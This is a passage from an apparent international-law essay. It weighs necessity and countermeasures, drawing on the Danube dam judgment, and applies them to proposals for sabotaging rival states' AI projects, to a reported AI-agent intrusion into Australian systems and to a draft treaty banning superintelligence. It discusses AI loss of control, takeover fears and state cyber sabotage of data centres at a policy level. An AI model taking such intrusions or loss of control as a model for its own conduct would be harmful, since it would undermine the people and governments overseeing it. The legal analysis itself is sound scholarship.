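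Australia may still think the United States owed it a duty of care, even though it made no claim. A government's silence counts as acceptance of a legal position only if the circumstances call for a reaction, and a minor intrusion with no known victims hardly does. Australia also had practical reasons not to raise the matter with the United States. It wanted OpenAI's help in investigating the intrusion, it was trying to attract investment from AI companies, and it was already arguing with the United States about technology policy. Several European governments had similar reasons for making no claim after Chernobyl, which did far more harm.

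The incident also does not show that Australia accepts a duty to compensate for harm caused by lawful activities. Nobody reported that Australia asked for compensation, and the law it is planning would punish companies that fail to take precautions.

The clearest practice so far concerns notice. Australia criticised OpenAI's delay and wants a deadline for reports, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome mandatory reporting. The rapid review was meant to inform Australia's work on common international standards for reporting safety incidents. If many countries adopted such rules, a State whose laboratories did not have to report intrusions abroad would find it harder to claim it had taken appropriate care. One government's plans cannot establish that standard of care. The responses of other countries whose organisations received OpenAI's notices would be better evidence,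 particularly if an agent had done serious damage in one of them.

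## A dam on the Danube, countermeasures and necessity

Australia took no countermeasures over the Medicare intrusion, so nobody had to decide how far it could have gone. The International Court of Justice decided such a question in September 1997, in a dispute over dams on the Danube. Hungary had stopped work on a project it was building jointly with Czechoslovakia because it thought the project dangerous, and Czechoslovakia had responded by diverting the river. Hungary pleaded necessity. Slovakia, which inherited the project when Czechoslovakia broke up, argued that the diversion was at least a lawful countermeasure. The Court rejected both arguments.

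### From joint project to diversion

Hungary and Czechoslovakia signed a treaty in 1977 to dam the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest, according to the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary / Slovakia)* (1997). A canal through Czechoslovak territory would take most of the river to a large power station at Gabčíkovo, with a smaller dam and power station downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary. The countries would split the cost and the electricity equally and own the main works jointly. They also promised to protect the river's water quality and the surrounding environment.

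The engineers planned to run Gabčíkovo mainly when demand for electricity was highest. A reservoir at Dunakiliti, on the border, would store water and release it through the turbines in surges, and the Nagymaros dam would even out the surges. Hungary came to fear that stagnant water in the reservoir would spoil the groundwater. It also feared that the riverbed below Nagymaros would erode, reducing the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

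Hungary had asked to slow the work in 1983 and to speed it up in February 1989. On 13 May 1989, after intense criticism of the project at home, it suspended work at Nagymaros. In July it suspended work at Dunakiliti, and in October it abandoned the work at Nagymaros. By then the Gabčíkovo dam was about 85 per cent complete, but Nagymaros had only dykes and a temporary barrier for construction.

Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work, and in October 1989 it warned that it would otherwise go ahead alone. A Bratislava engineering firm later outlined seven alternatives. Only one, Variant C, did not need Hungary's cooperation. This plan moved the diversion about ten kilometres upstream to Čunovo, where both banks belonged to Czechoslovakia.

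Work on Variant C began in November 1991. Hungary demanded that the work stop, and on 19 May 1992 gave notice that it would terminate the treaty on 25 May. Czechoslovakia started closing the river on 23 October 1992 and sent 80 to 90 per cent of its water into the canal.

### The test for necessity

Necessity is now in Article 25 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces. A State that has broken an obligation may rely on the plea only if:

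- its act was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril;
- the act did not seriously impair an essential interest of the State to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole;
- the obligation does not itself exclude the plea;
- the State did not contribute to the situation of necessity.

The Court applied the ILC's 1980 draft, which was nearly the same, and held that the conditions relevant to the case reflected customary law. It added that a State must meet all the conditions and is not the sole judge of whether it has.

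None of these conditions requires the other State to have done anything wrong. Two of the International Law Commission's examples involved lawful activities, carrying oil and hunting seals on the high seas. In 1967 the Liberian tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, outside British waters, and began to spill its oil. After other methods failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil, and no State protested. In 1893 Russia banned seal hunting in part of the high seas because unrestricted hunting threatened to wipe out the seals.

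A state can therefore plead necessity in responding to a dangerous activity even if that activity is lawful. The four-step argument concerns only countermeasures, so a government that lost on every step could still plead necessity, though it would have difficulty proving the peril.

### Why Hungary's fears were not enough

The Court readily accepted that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but not that Hungary had faced a grave and imminent peril in 1989. Although a peril is a risk rather than actual damage, the Court said that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril is not enough. It took "imminent" to mean immediate or close at hand. A distant peril could count as imminent only if it was already certain and inevitable.

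At Nagymaros, Hungary's fears about the reservoir depended on how much the power stations would run at peak hours, and the two countries had not yet settled the operating rules. The danger to Budapest's wells looked more serious. But dredging for building materials had already deepened the riverbed near them before 1980, so the Court thought that much of the peril had existed for years and did not come entirely from the project.

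Hungary's own scientists weakened its case at Gabčíkovo. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences reported in June 1989 that there were too few data to evaluate the environmental effects, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works were complete. The Court concluded that the peril, however grave, was not certain enough to be imminent.

The Court also thought Hungary had other options. It could have dumped gravel into the river below Nagymaros to replace what the current washed away, or treated river water to give Budapest drinking water. Both would have cost more, but the Court did not regard cost as decisive. At Gabčíkovo, Hungary could have controlled some of the flow, since the Dunakiliti dam stood on its territory. The two governments were also still negotiating, and might have agreed to change the project or extend its deadlines.

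Finally, the Court held that Hungary had helped to bring about any necessity there was. Hungary had signed the treaty after many scientific studies, and had asked to speed up the work only three months before stopping it. By fourteen votes to one, the Court found that Hungary had not been entitled to suspend and abandon the works.

Hungary had also accused Czechoslovakia of breaking the treaty's environmental articles before 1989 by ignoring new evidence of danger. Such a breach might have supported a countermeasure, but by the end of the case Hungary was using the accusation mainly to support its plea of necessity. The breach would also have been hard to prove, because the Court found that both sides had contributed to the failure to agree on environmental measures.

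Under the judgment, an uncertain future harm is a weak basis for necessity, even if the harm would be very large. The Prevention Articles cover unlikely disasters, but necessity requires a peril that is both grave and sufficiently established, and extreme gravity probably cannot make up for weak proof. Suppose a dam has a 2 per cent chance of bursting over the next fifty years, and a burst would kill 100,000 people in the country downstream. The State that permits the dam owes its neighbour precautions. But if the neighbour broke a trade treaty to make that State drain the reservoir, it would struggle to show that the peril was imminent.

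### Compensation under Article 27

Even a successful plea of necessity would not have freed Hungary from the treaty. The Court explained that necessity only excuses a State from responsibility for not performing an obligation, and that the duty to perform revives when the necessity ends. Article 27 of the Articles on State Responsibility now contains the same rule, and leaves open whether the State must compensate for any material loss the act caused.

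Article 27 does not specify when compensation is due or how much is owed. The International Law Commission explained that without the possibility of compensation, a State might shift the burden of defending its own interests onto an innocent one. Hungary accepted that necessity would not remove its duty to compensate Czechoslovakia.

In the argument about AI, the State that permits the danger may have to pay, whereas under Article 27 the State that acts against the danger may have to. If a government blocks a neighbour's exports in breach of a treaty to stop a hazardous project, and necessity excuses the breach, the neighbour's exporters may still lose $50 million. Their government could claim that money even though nobody had acted wrongfully.

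### When Czechoslovakia's breach began

Hungary gave five reasons for terminating the treaty in 1992, including necessity and Czechoslovakia's work on Variant C. The Court rejected them all. It held that Hungary had invoked Variant C too early. Until October 1992 Czechoslovakia had only been building on its own territory, and it could have abandoned the works if the two sides had reached agreement. The Court treated this as preparation for a wrongful act, which is not itself wrongful, and held that Czechoslovakia breached the treaty only when it diverted the water.

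The Court approved the construction of Variant C by only nine votes to six. Its President, Stephen Schwebel, voted against because he thought building it was inseparable from putting it into operation.

The ruling is discouraging for a State whose neighbour is building something dangerous, unless the neighbour has already broken a duty that applies before work starts, as Costa Rica did with its border road.

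Hungary had also relied on breaches of other treaties and of general international law. The Court replied that only a material breach of a treaty entitles the other party to terminate that treaty. Other breaches may justify countermeasures, which suspend obligations but do not end them. So if a State licensed a hazardous plant without assessing the danger abroad, its neighbour might be able to suspend an unrelated fishing treaty, but could not terminate it for that reason.

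### Variant C as a countermeasure

Slovakia mainly argued that Variant C was lawful because, when one party makes it impossible to carry out a treaty exactly, the other may carry it out as nearly as possible. The Court did not decide whether such a principle exists, because Variant C went beyond the treaty. The treaty provided for joint ownership and operation, and Czechoslovakia had taken sole control. Slovakia also argued that Czechoslovakia had a duty to limit its own losses. The Court answered that such a duty might affect the amount of damages but could not excuse a wrongful act.

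That left countermeasures, and the Court went through the conditions for them.

| Condition | The Court's finding on Variant C |
|---|---|
| It responds to an earlier wrongful act | Met, because Hungary had suspended and abandoned the works unlawfully |
| It is directed at the responsible State | Met |
| The injured State has first called on the other to comply | Met, because Czechoslovakia had asked Hungary many times to resume work |
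| Its effects are commensurate with the injury | Not met |
| It aims to induce compliance and is therefore reversible | Not decided, because Variant C had already failed |

Czechoslovakia had suffered a serious injury. It had invested heavily, Gabčíkovo was nearly finished, and the Court accepted that leaving the system unused would have caused considerable financial losses and possibly environmental problems. Czechoslovakia could have terminated the treaty because of Hungary's breach, but this would not have helped complete the project.

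The Court nevertheless found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had deprived Hungary of its equitable and reasonable share of the Danube's resources. Every country along the river has a right to such a share. Hungary had this right independently of the 1977 treaty, and did not forfeit it by breaking the treaty. The diversion also had continuing effects on the ecology of the Szigetköz, the Hungarian wetland beside the old riverbed.

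Hungary had agreed to a diversion in 1977, and the joint plan would have left as little as 50 cubic metres per second in the old riverbed, apart from the water for its side-arms. The amount of water alone therefore does not explain the result. Hungary had agreed on the basis that it would help control the system and receive half the benefits, and under Variant C it got neither.

The Court did more than compare losses. The Air Service tribunal had compared two restrictions on airlines, which were at least similar in kind. On the Danube, by contrast, Hungary had withheld work it owed under a treaty, and Czechoslovakia had taken a natural resource on which Hungarian land depended. The ILC later included the Court's phrase "the rights in question" in its rule on proportionality, Article 51.

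Five of the fifteen judges in the International Court of Justice's *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case (1997) thought that Czechoslovakia had been entitled to put Variant C into operation. Judge Vereshchetin argued in his dissent that doing so was a lawful countermeasure for as long as Hungary persisted in its breach. Judge Gonzalo Parra-Aranguren, also dissenting, added that joint operation makes sense only if both sides are willing to cooperate, and that at the time Hungary would discuss only ending the treaty.

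He had a point, because Czechoslovakia could not operate the system jointly with a partner that refused to take part. But this does not explain why Czechoslovakia should keep all the benefits. It could perhaps have run the power station while setting aside Hungary's share of the electricity, or left more water in the old riverbed. The majority did not say whether either would have been enough, so the judgment gives little guidance on how far a countermeasure may go.

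The Danube dam case shows that proving a breach settles whether a State may take countermeasures, but not how far they may go. Even if a State licensed a dangerous factory without assessing the risk abroad, its neighbour could not respond by taking over a river they both depend on.

The Court held that the 1977 treaty was still in force and that the two countries should run the dam at Čunovo jointly unless they agreed otherwise. It did not order Slovakia to demolish the dam. Nagymaros no longer needed to be built, since both sides had given up on running Gabčíkovo at peak hours. Each country owed the other compensation for its wrongful acts, and the Court suggested that they might cancel their claims against each other.

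### Whether the bar is too high

Géza Herczegh, the Court's Hungarian judge, cast the only vote for Hungary on the suspension of the works. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Herczegh*, Herczegh (1997) accepted that the conditions for necessity should be strict but thought Hungary had met them at Nagymaros. More than 500 wells near the dam site supplied Budapest, a city of two million people. He considered it certain that the dam would erode the riverbed and reduce the wells' yield, even if nobody could say by how much or how soon. He relied partly on Slovakia's own evidence that dams upstream in Austria had caused such erosion around Bratislava.

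He objected mainly to the Court's understanding of imminence. There would be no immediate peril before the dam was built, and the damage afterwards would be permanent. He argued that, on the majority's reasoning, Hungary should have finished the dam and waited for the wells to run dry. He insisted that States have a duty to prevent harm, not merely to repair it.

Herczegh also doubted that the alternatives were realistic. The two branches of the river beside the wells were together about a kilometre wide and 70 kilometres long, so they would have required an enormous amount of gravel. On the harm to Czechoslovakia, he noted that Gabčíkovo was working normally in 1997 without the Nagymaros dam. He was less sure about Dunakiliti, where he found necessity "debatable".

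Some of the majority's reasoning supports him. When it discussed how the two countries should run the system in future, the Court called for vigilance and prevention because environmental damage is often irreversible and reparation has its limits. It did not apply this reasoning to Hungary's decision in 1989. Vice-President Christopher Weeramantry, who voted with the majority, wrote that Hungary's arguments could well have been conclusive if environmental harm had been the only consideration, but he thought the Court also had to weigh Slovakia's need for development.

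Herczegh seems right about timing. If a project will cause irreversible harm once it is complete, the last chance to prevent the harm may come years before anyone suffers it. A test based only on how soon the harm will arrive would then make the plea useless. The majority partly allowed for this by accepting that a distant peril can be imminent if it is inevitable. But few forecasts about a new technology can meet that standard, and by the time one does, it may be too late to act.

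His case on the facts is weaker. The majority had a reasonable answer about the wells, since dredging had already lowered the riverbed, and the Hungarian government itself had told Czechoslovakia that the harmful effects were not certain. If a court accepted such doubts as a peril, governments could easily escape treaties they had come to regret. Hungary's newly critical public and sudden change of policy made this a real concern.

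The International Law Commission was slightly less strict in its later commentary on Article 25. It wrote that some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily rule out the plea, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. This could help a State that can prove a serious danger but cannot prove that disaster will follow. It would not have helped Hungary much, because Hungary's own experts had said that the evidence was not yet available.

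Compensation might make a lower bar for necessity more acceptable. A government that had to pay for its neighbour's losses would have a reason not to raise false alarms, and the neighbour would not bear the whole cost of a mistake. Hungary had offered to compensate Czechoslovakia. But Article 27 leaves open whether compensation is owed, so a State whose project was stopped on a mistaken forecast could not be sure of recovering its losses.

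## Sabotage of a rival's AI project and the search for a breach

Hungary and Czechoslovakia had a treaty, but rival AI powers have none, and a much-discussed proposal for restraining them does not depend on one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that States can deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to disable them. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

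Disabling another country's data centre would normally breach some obligation to that country. To excuse this as a countermeasure, a government would have to identify the wrongful act it was responding to.

### What the proposal claims about legality

The proposal starts from two fears about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A government racing to build it might lose control of it, endangering everyone, or might keep control and use it to dominate its rivals. In either case, Hendrycks and colleagues expect the rivals to act before the project succeeds, beginning with espionage and, in the extreme, ending with military strikes on data centres. They want governments to agree on the order of escalation, build data centres away from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks ordinary AI services by mistake.

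Much of this is a prediction. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, restates it as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and therefore stop their rivals by force. The forecast could be right even if using that force is illegal.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) made the legal claim later, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replying to critics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, who had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". They argue that this criticism mistakes self-defence for aggression. In their view, it is the pursuit of total dominance that is coercive and "can be considered an act of war", and sabotage can be a proportionate response to it.

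The tests in the UN Charter are "use of force" and "armed attack", not "act of war". Article 2(4) prohibits the threat or use of force, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence against an armed attack, which many governments take to include an imminent one. Training a model is not an attack, even if the government training it might later use the model to carry one out. In 1981 Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq that it believed would be used to produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter.

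Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that a State facing a superintelligent rival might have no later chance to defend itself. Judge Herczegh made a similar point about the Danube dam: the last moment to prevent a harm may come long before the harm occurs. This is a serious argument for changing the law, but existing law does not accept it.

In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice reasoned that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it is an unlawful threat. A government that announced it would bomb any data centre above a certain size might therefore breach the UN Charter even if it never attacked one.

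Customary law grows from what States do openly and believe to be lawful, so sabotage that every government denies contributes little to it. Norms may still adapt as governments understand the stakes, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect.

The proposal does not fit the law of countermeasures either. Hendrycks and Khoja write that States would disrupt projects they perceive as imminent threats, "not in response to an attack", and that the deterrent works whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. A countermeasure must respond to a wrong that has already happened and pressure the wrongdoer to end it, so the wrongdoer needs to know who is acting and why. Evidence is also a problem. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, objects that outsiders have limited visibility into AI development and that the red lines are unclear. A government that sabotaged a rival's project because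 it misjudged what the rival was doing would itself be the wrongdoer.

### Corn and Jensen: no breach, and perhaps no need for one

Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, asked whether the United States could lawfully sabotage the data China uses to develop AI. They make the full argument in *“Attacking” Big Data* (2023) and summarise it in *Attacking Big Data*, published by the Lieber Institute at the West Point military academy.

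They first asked whether China had done anything that would justify a response. They thought it "extremely unlikely" that developing AI amounts to a use of force or an imminent armed attack, which rules out self-defence. They then considered the rule against intervention, which a State breaks by coercing another over matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political system. They concluded that in most cases China's AI research does not do this either. If it did, that would "perhaps open the door" to countermeasures. The finding seems right, since training better models than other countries does not force them to do anything.

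On this view the United States could not rely on countermeasures. But Corn and Jensen argue that it might not need to, because cyber sabotage, like espionage, is not wrongful in itself. Most operations would fall well short of a use of force. An operation might still be an unlawful intervention if it aimed to dictate China's choices or deprive it of a protected prerogative. Corn and Jensen think a carefully limited operation could avoid this, though they stress that they are not recommending one.

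The scope for lawful sabotage is probably narrower than this suggests. France and the African Union would treat any intrusion into a State's systems as a violation of sovereignty. Most Western States judge an intrusion by its effects, but even they might object to sabotage that ruined months of training, since that comes close to loss of function. An operation mild enough to be lawful might not stop the project.

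The motive also makes the sabotage harder to defend legally. A government that sabotages a rival's AI programme because it thinks the programme could kill everyone wants the rival to give the programme up. It is therefore trying to dictate the rival's policy, which is what makes an intervention unlawful on Corn and Jensen's own account. A saboteur who only wanted to gain a few months in a commercial race would have a better defence. If such operations are lawful, the law also permits China to carry them out against American laboratories.

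The prohibitions on force and intervention also concern only what one State deliberately does to another. A government that carelessly lets a company build something uncontrollable breaches neither. The finding that China's research does not breach either rule therefore leaves open whether a State might breach a duty of care.

### Druzin, Boute and Ramsden: a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that States already have a duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They combine the precautionary principle with the right to life. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. The right to life requires governments to protect people from foreseeable threats, not just to refrain from killing them.

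The content of the duty comes mostly from human rights cases. The European Court of Human Rights has required governments to regulate dangerous activities near people's homes, such as waste sites and reservoirs, including their licensing, operation and supervision. The Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in a 2019 general comment that a State may violate the right to life even if nobody dies. The Inter-American Court has held that States can be responsible for damage that activities on their territory cause to people abroad. Druzin and colleagues conclude that a government must keep assessing the risks of AI and have a licensing and supervision system to deal with them. The threat need not come from a human being, so a rogue AI system would count.

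This would help a worried State because it avoids the ILC's requirement of physical consequences and the dispute over whether the duty of prevention covers only environmental harm. Truby, in *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, an article for the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, likewise combines due diligence, the prevention of transboundary harm and the protection of life to argue for action before a crisis.

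Druzin and colleagues acknowledge legal authority against their position. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst has argued that in general international law the principle applies only to the environment. In cases about police protection, the European Court has required a "real and immediate risk" to life.

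One of their authorities is also weaker than it looks. They cite a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders against Australia, in which the Human Rights Committee considered the threat that rising seas might make the islands uninhabitable in ten to fifteen years. The Committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because the government still had time to act. A government accused over AI would also argue that it still had time to act.

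The argument is strongest on the duty to regulate dangerous activities, but that duty may not bind the States that matter most. China signed the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1998 but has not ratified it. The United States is a party, but has long denied that the Covenant applies outside its territory. A worried government would have to rely on a customary right to life, and its opponent would dispute how far that right reaches across borders. The government would also have trouble showing that it was itself injured, since the duty protects people and the parties to such treaties owe it to all the other parties alike.

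### The case from prevention

The best case for a breach therefore rests mainly on the duty of prevention, supported by the right to life. Suppose informed people see a real chance that a training run will cause physical damage abroad. If the government of the State where the run takes place has not assessed the danger, regulated the run, or notified and consulted the States at risk, that omission is the wrongful act, and it continues until the government acts.

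Opinio Juris' *International Law for a Fragile World* (2026) makes a common complaint about AI and international law, that legal doctrines presuppose traceable decisions and attributable conduct, while the harm from AI emerges from the interaction of many designers, operators and adaptive systems. That makes it hard to establish who caused an accident. This case avoids the problem because a missing assessment is one government's failure and usually has a date.

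But this case applies only to a government that might lose control of its AI. The sabotage proposal also responds to the fear that a government will keep perfect control of its AI and use it to dominate its rivals. That government has breached no duty of prevention, because the Prevention Articles do not cover harm that comes from a government's own later decisions. A rival might fear it more than a careless government, but would have no countermeasure against it.

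Even against a careless government, most sabotage would fail the test of purpose. If the saboteur would continue after the other government adopted proper rules, the aim is to end the project, and a breach of the duty to assess or consult does not entitle anyone to do that. Wrecking a training run does not produce an assessment, and it may destroy the evidence needed for one.

A temporary interruption would be easier to justify as a countermeasure, for instance one that paused a training run until the government had examined it and then let it continue. This would resemble the suspension during consultations in Article 11 of the Prevention Articles, although that provision is probably not customary law. The company would lose time and money that it could not recover, but a countermeasure needs to be reversible only as far as possible. A government that interfered with a complicated system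 would still have to be confident that it could undo the interference.

Sabotage used as a countermeasure would also have to be proportionate. The International Court of Justice held that Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube was disproportionate, even though Hungary had broken their treaty first. A data centre may serve hospitals and banks as well as the laboratory, and disabling all of them over a missing report would be hard to defend. Countermeasures could not involve force, whatever the breach, which rules out strikes on buildings and probably cyberattacks that cause comparable destruction.

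If a company rents computers in a third country, sabotage there breaches an obligation to that country, and carelessness by the company's home government does not excuse the breach.

Secrecy conflicts with the duties to call on the other State to comply and to give notice. Some governments consider notice unrealistic for cyber operations. In 2018 the British Attorney General, Jeremy Wright, said that the United Kingdom did not accept that a State responding to a covert cyber intrusion must always give prior notice. He argued that notice could expose sensitive capabilities.

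A government could perhaps keep its methods secret while making its demand in public. It might call for an assessment, be refused, and then act without saying how. But the other government would have no reason to comply unless it connected the disruption with the demand. If it took the disruption for a hardware fault, it would repair the machines and start again, and the sabotage would have delayed the project without persuading the government to regulate it.

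The prevention case therefore supports ordinary countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty benefit, much better than it supports sabotage.

### One project, four versions

Suppose a laboratory in an imaginary country, Norland, is about to train a model far more capable than any before it. Earlier tests suggest that the model might break into industrial control systems. Westmark, a rival country, makes the chips Norland uses, and it fears for its own power grid. An aviation treaty requires Westmark to let Norland's airlines land at its airports. Nobody has suffered harm yet. What Westmark may do depends on how Norland has behaved and what it has promised.

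| Version | Has Norland committed a wrongful act? | What Westmark may claim | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norland regulates the laboratory with care | Probably not | Continued consultation and monitoring | None |
| Norland refuses to assess the risk or consult | Yes, if the duty of prevention covers AI | The missing assessment and consultation | Non-forcible pressure to obtain them |
| Norland's own agency runs the project | Not for that reason alone | The same precautions | Only if Norland has omitted them |
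| Norland has joined a treaty banning the run | Yes, once the run passes the treaty's limit | An end to the run | Non-forcible pressure to end it, subject to the treaty's procedures |

Westmark may use retorsion in every version, because retorsion does not require a prior wrongful act. Westmark may also plead necessity in every version, but it would have to prove a grave and imminent peril, and a test result suggesting what the model might do would probably not be enough.

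### Careful regulation, and the chips

In the first version, Norland's government has independent experts assess the run, sends the results to Westmark and waits for a reply. It consults in good faith and attaches conditions to the licence. Westmark still objects, and Norland lets the run go ahead. The four-step argument about AI is right in this case. The activity is lawful, nobody has breached a duty, and Westmark cannot suspend the aviation treaty. If the model later damaged Westmark's grid despite these precautions, the victims could try to claim from the laboratory, but Norland would probably owe nothing unless it had agreed to pay.

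Westmark can still refuse to sell chips. This is probably its most effective lawful reply, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips and few countries can make them. Westmark would not have to prove any danger, announce its reasons or lift the ban when Norland improved its rules. It could also bar the laboratory's executives from entering the country. *Scenario 17*, an exercise from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, considers travel bans and asset freezes against individuals as well as countermeasures against a State.

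Chip controls are retorsion only if Westmark has not promised to trade. If both countries belong to the World Trade Organization, Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade generally prohibits export bans, so Westmark would need an exception. In December 2022, China complained to the organisation that the United States had broken this rule by restricting sales of advanced chips two months earlier. The United States answered that the organisation was not the place to judge matters of national security.

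In 2019, however, a panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether the security exception applied. If the exception covers the ban, the ban is lawful and Norland's conduct does not matter. If it does not, Westmark has broken its promise, and it could not justify the ban as a countermeasure if Norland had done nothing wrong. Westmark's legal position is even more doubtful if it also forbids foreign companies to sell foreign-made chips to Norland, because other governments may deny its authority to regulate those companies.

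### Refusal to assess or consult

In the second version, Norland's government calls the danger speculative, orders no assessment and leaves Westmark's letters unanswered. Westmark may now claim that Norland is in breach. It can ask for an assessment, take the dispute to a court if both countries have accepted that court's jurisdiction, and consider countermeasures.

Suspending the landing rights of Norland's airlines would be a reasonable choice. Westmark would first call on Norland to assess the run, then give notice and offer to negotiate. The measure would be directed at Norland, and Westmark could reverse it within a day. Westmark would still act at its own risk, because a court might decide that the duty to assess does not cover AI. In that case Westmark could pay the airlines' losses, whereas it could not easily make up for a ruined laboratory.

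Once Norland had carried out a proper assessment and consulted, Westmark would have to restore the flights. The situation would then be the same as in the first version, and the run could go ahead.

The outcome might differ if the assessment found a serious danger and Norland licensed the run without adequate safeguards. Westmark could then argue that the precautions themselves fell short. Relying on the climate opinion, it might demand that Norland withdraw the licence until the safeguards were in place. This is the strongest claim Westmark could plausibly make under the duty of prevention, and no court has yet found that inadequate precautions breached that duty before any material harm occurred.

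Westmark's allies might want to help, particularly if they shared the danger. *Countermeasures of Others* notes that States have begun to raise the possibility of cooperating on countermeasures, including against cyber operations. An ally that Norland should also have notified could claim that it was itself injured, so it would not need to rely on any new rule about collective action.

### A project run by the State

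In the third version, Norland's defence ministry trains the model itself. The ministry is an organ of the State, so its staff's conduct is attributed to Norland, and Norland could not claim to be unaware of the training. But an act is wrongful only if it also breaches an international obligation. If a private company may train the model without breaching international law, a ministry may too. Norland still has to assess the risk and consult, and Westmark's right to take countermeasures would still depend on whether Norland had done so.

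Military secrecy would make this much harder to find out. Norland could invoke national security to withhold the details, though not the general nature of the danger. A State that has joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also determine, while it studies or develops a new weapon, whether international law would prohibit its use. China is a party to the protocol, but the United States is not. This review could expose a problem early, but the protocol does not require States to show the review to anyone.

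Westmark may mainly fear what Norland would do with a working model, and the law does little to address that fear. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, criticises the rules on military force for covering only how wars begin and how States fight them, when design choices made in peacetime may shape both. Norland is currently free to develop a powerful military system, just as it is free to develop a powerful conventional weapon that no treaty bans. It would commit a wrongful act if it threatened Westmark with force or used the system to coerce it.

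State ownership also weakens the argument that sabotage breaks no rule. Corn and Jensen thought that whether data is public or private may affect whether it falls within the matters a State decides for itself. Tampering with a defence ministry's systems looks like interference with a governmental function, which even most Western States regard as a violation of sovereignty. Westmark would have fewer lawful ways to disrupt this project than a private one, even though it would have more reason to fear it.

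### A treaty that bans the run

No treaty prohibits advanced AI, but there are detailed drafts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China, but concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to halt the development of advanced AI.

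Their draft forbids each party to develop superintelligence and requires it to prevent anyone else from doing so in its territory. It bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the ban would stop new runs on the scale of some existing models, although people could keep using those models. Unauthorised development beyond the limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says. Parties also may not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

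If Norland and Westmark had both joined such a treaty, Norland would commit a wrongful act when the run passed the limit, even if the laboratory was private, the safeguards were excellent and nothing went wrong. Westmark would not need to prove a risk or argue about physical consequences. It could demand that the run stop, which it could not do in the other versions. The run would no longer be an activity "not prohibited by international law" between these two countries, and Norland could not keep it going by offering to pay for any damage.

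A ban would also help settle which countries are injured by a breach. Every party to a treaty counts as injured if a breach radically changes the position of all the parties, and the ILC gave disarmament treaties as an example. A ban on superintelligence would be very similar, since each country would give up the race only because the others did. Every party could then take countermeasures over a single illegal training run.

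When one party seriously breaches a treaty of this kind, the law of treaties also allows the others to suspend their own performance. That would be self-defeating, because they would then be free to train banned models themselves. Suspending obligations in some other field, such as landing rights, would work better.

Before taking countermeasures, Westmark would normally have to use the treaty's own procedures. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, a State accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The coalition's Executive Council can order an inspection by consensus, and the host must then give access within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, it may call for sanctions or require the State to give up hardware. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories.

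The most controversial article authorises "Protective Actions", from cyber operations to military strikes, where there is credible evidence that a State or other actor is pursuing, or is about to pursue, superintelligence in violation of the draft. These actions must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, a last resort. Scher and colleagues base the article on the right of self-defence, and the parties promise not to treat such actions as aggression.

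Parties to an agreement could make much interference with each other's AI projects lawful by consenting to it in advance. If Norland had agreed that other parties might disable an illegal run by cyber means, a party that did so within the agreed terms would not need to rely on the law of countermeasures. It is much more doubtful that advance consent could make military force lawful. Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, obligations under the Charter prevail over those in any other treaty, and States cannot contract out of the ban on aggression. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as precedent, but the fact that governments carry out such strikes does not make them lawful.

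### States outside the treaty

A treaty does not bind a country that has not accepted it. Suppose a third country, Ostria, does not join and trains the same model. Ostria has broken no promise, so its training run remains lawful in itself, and one of the first three versions applies. The treaty's members can stop selling Ostria chips, subject to their trade agreements, and can insist that it meet its customary duty of prevention. Their promise not to regard Protective Actions as aggression does not bind Ostria.

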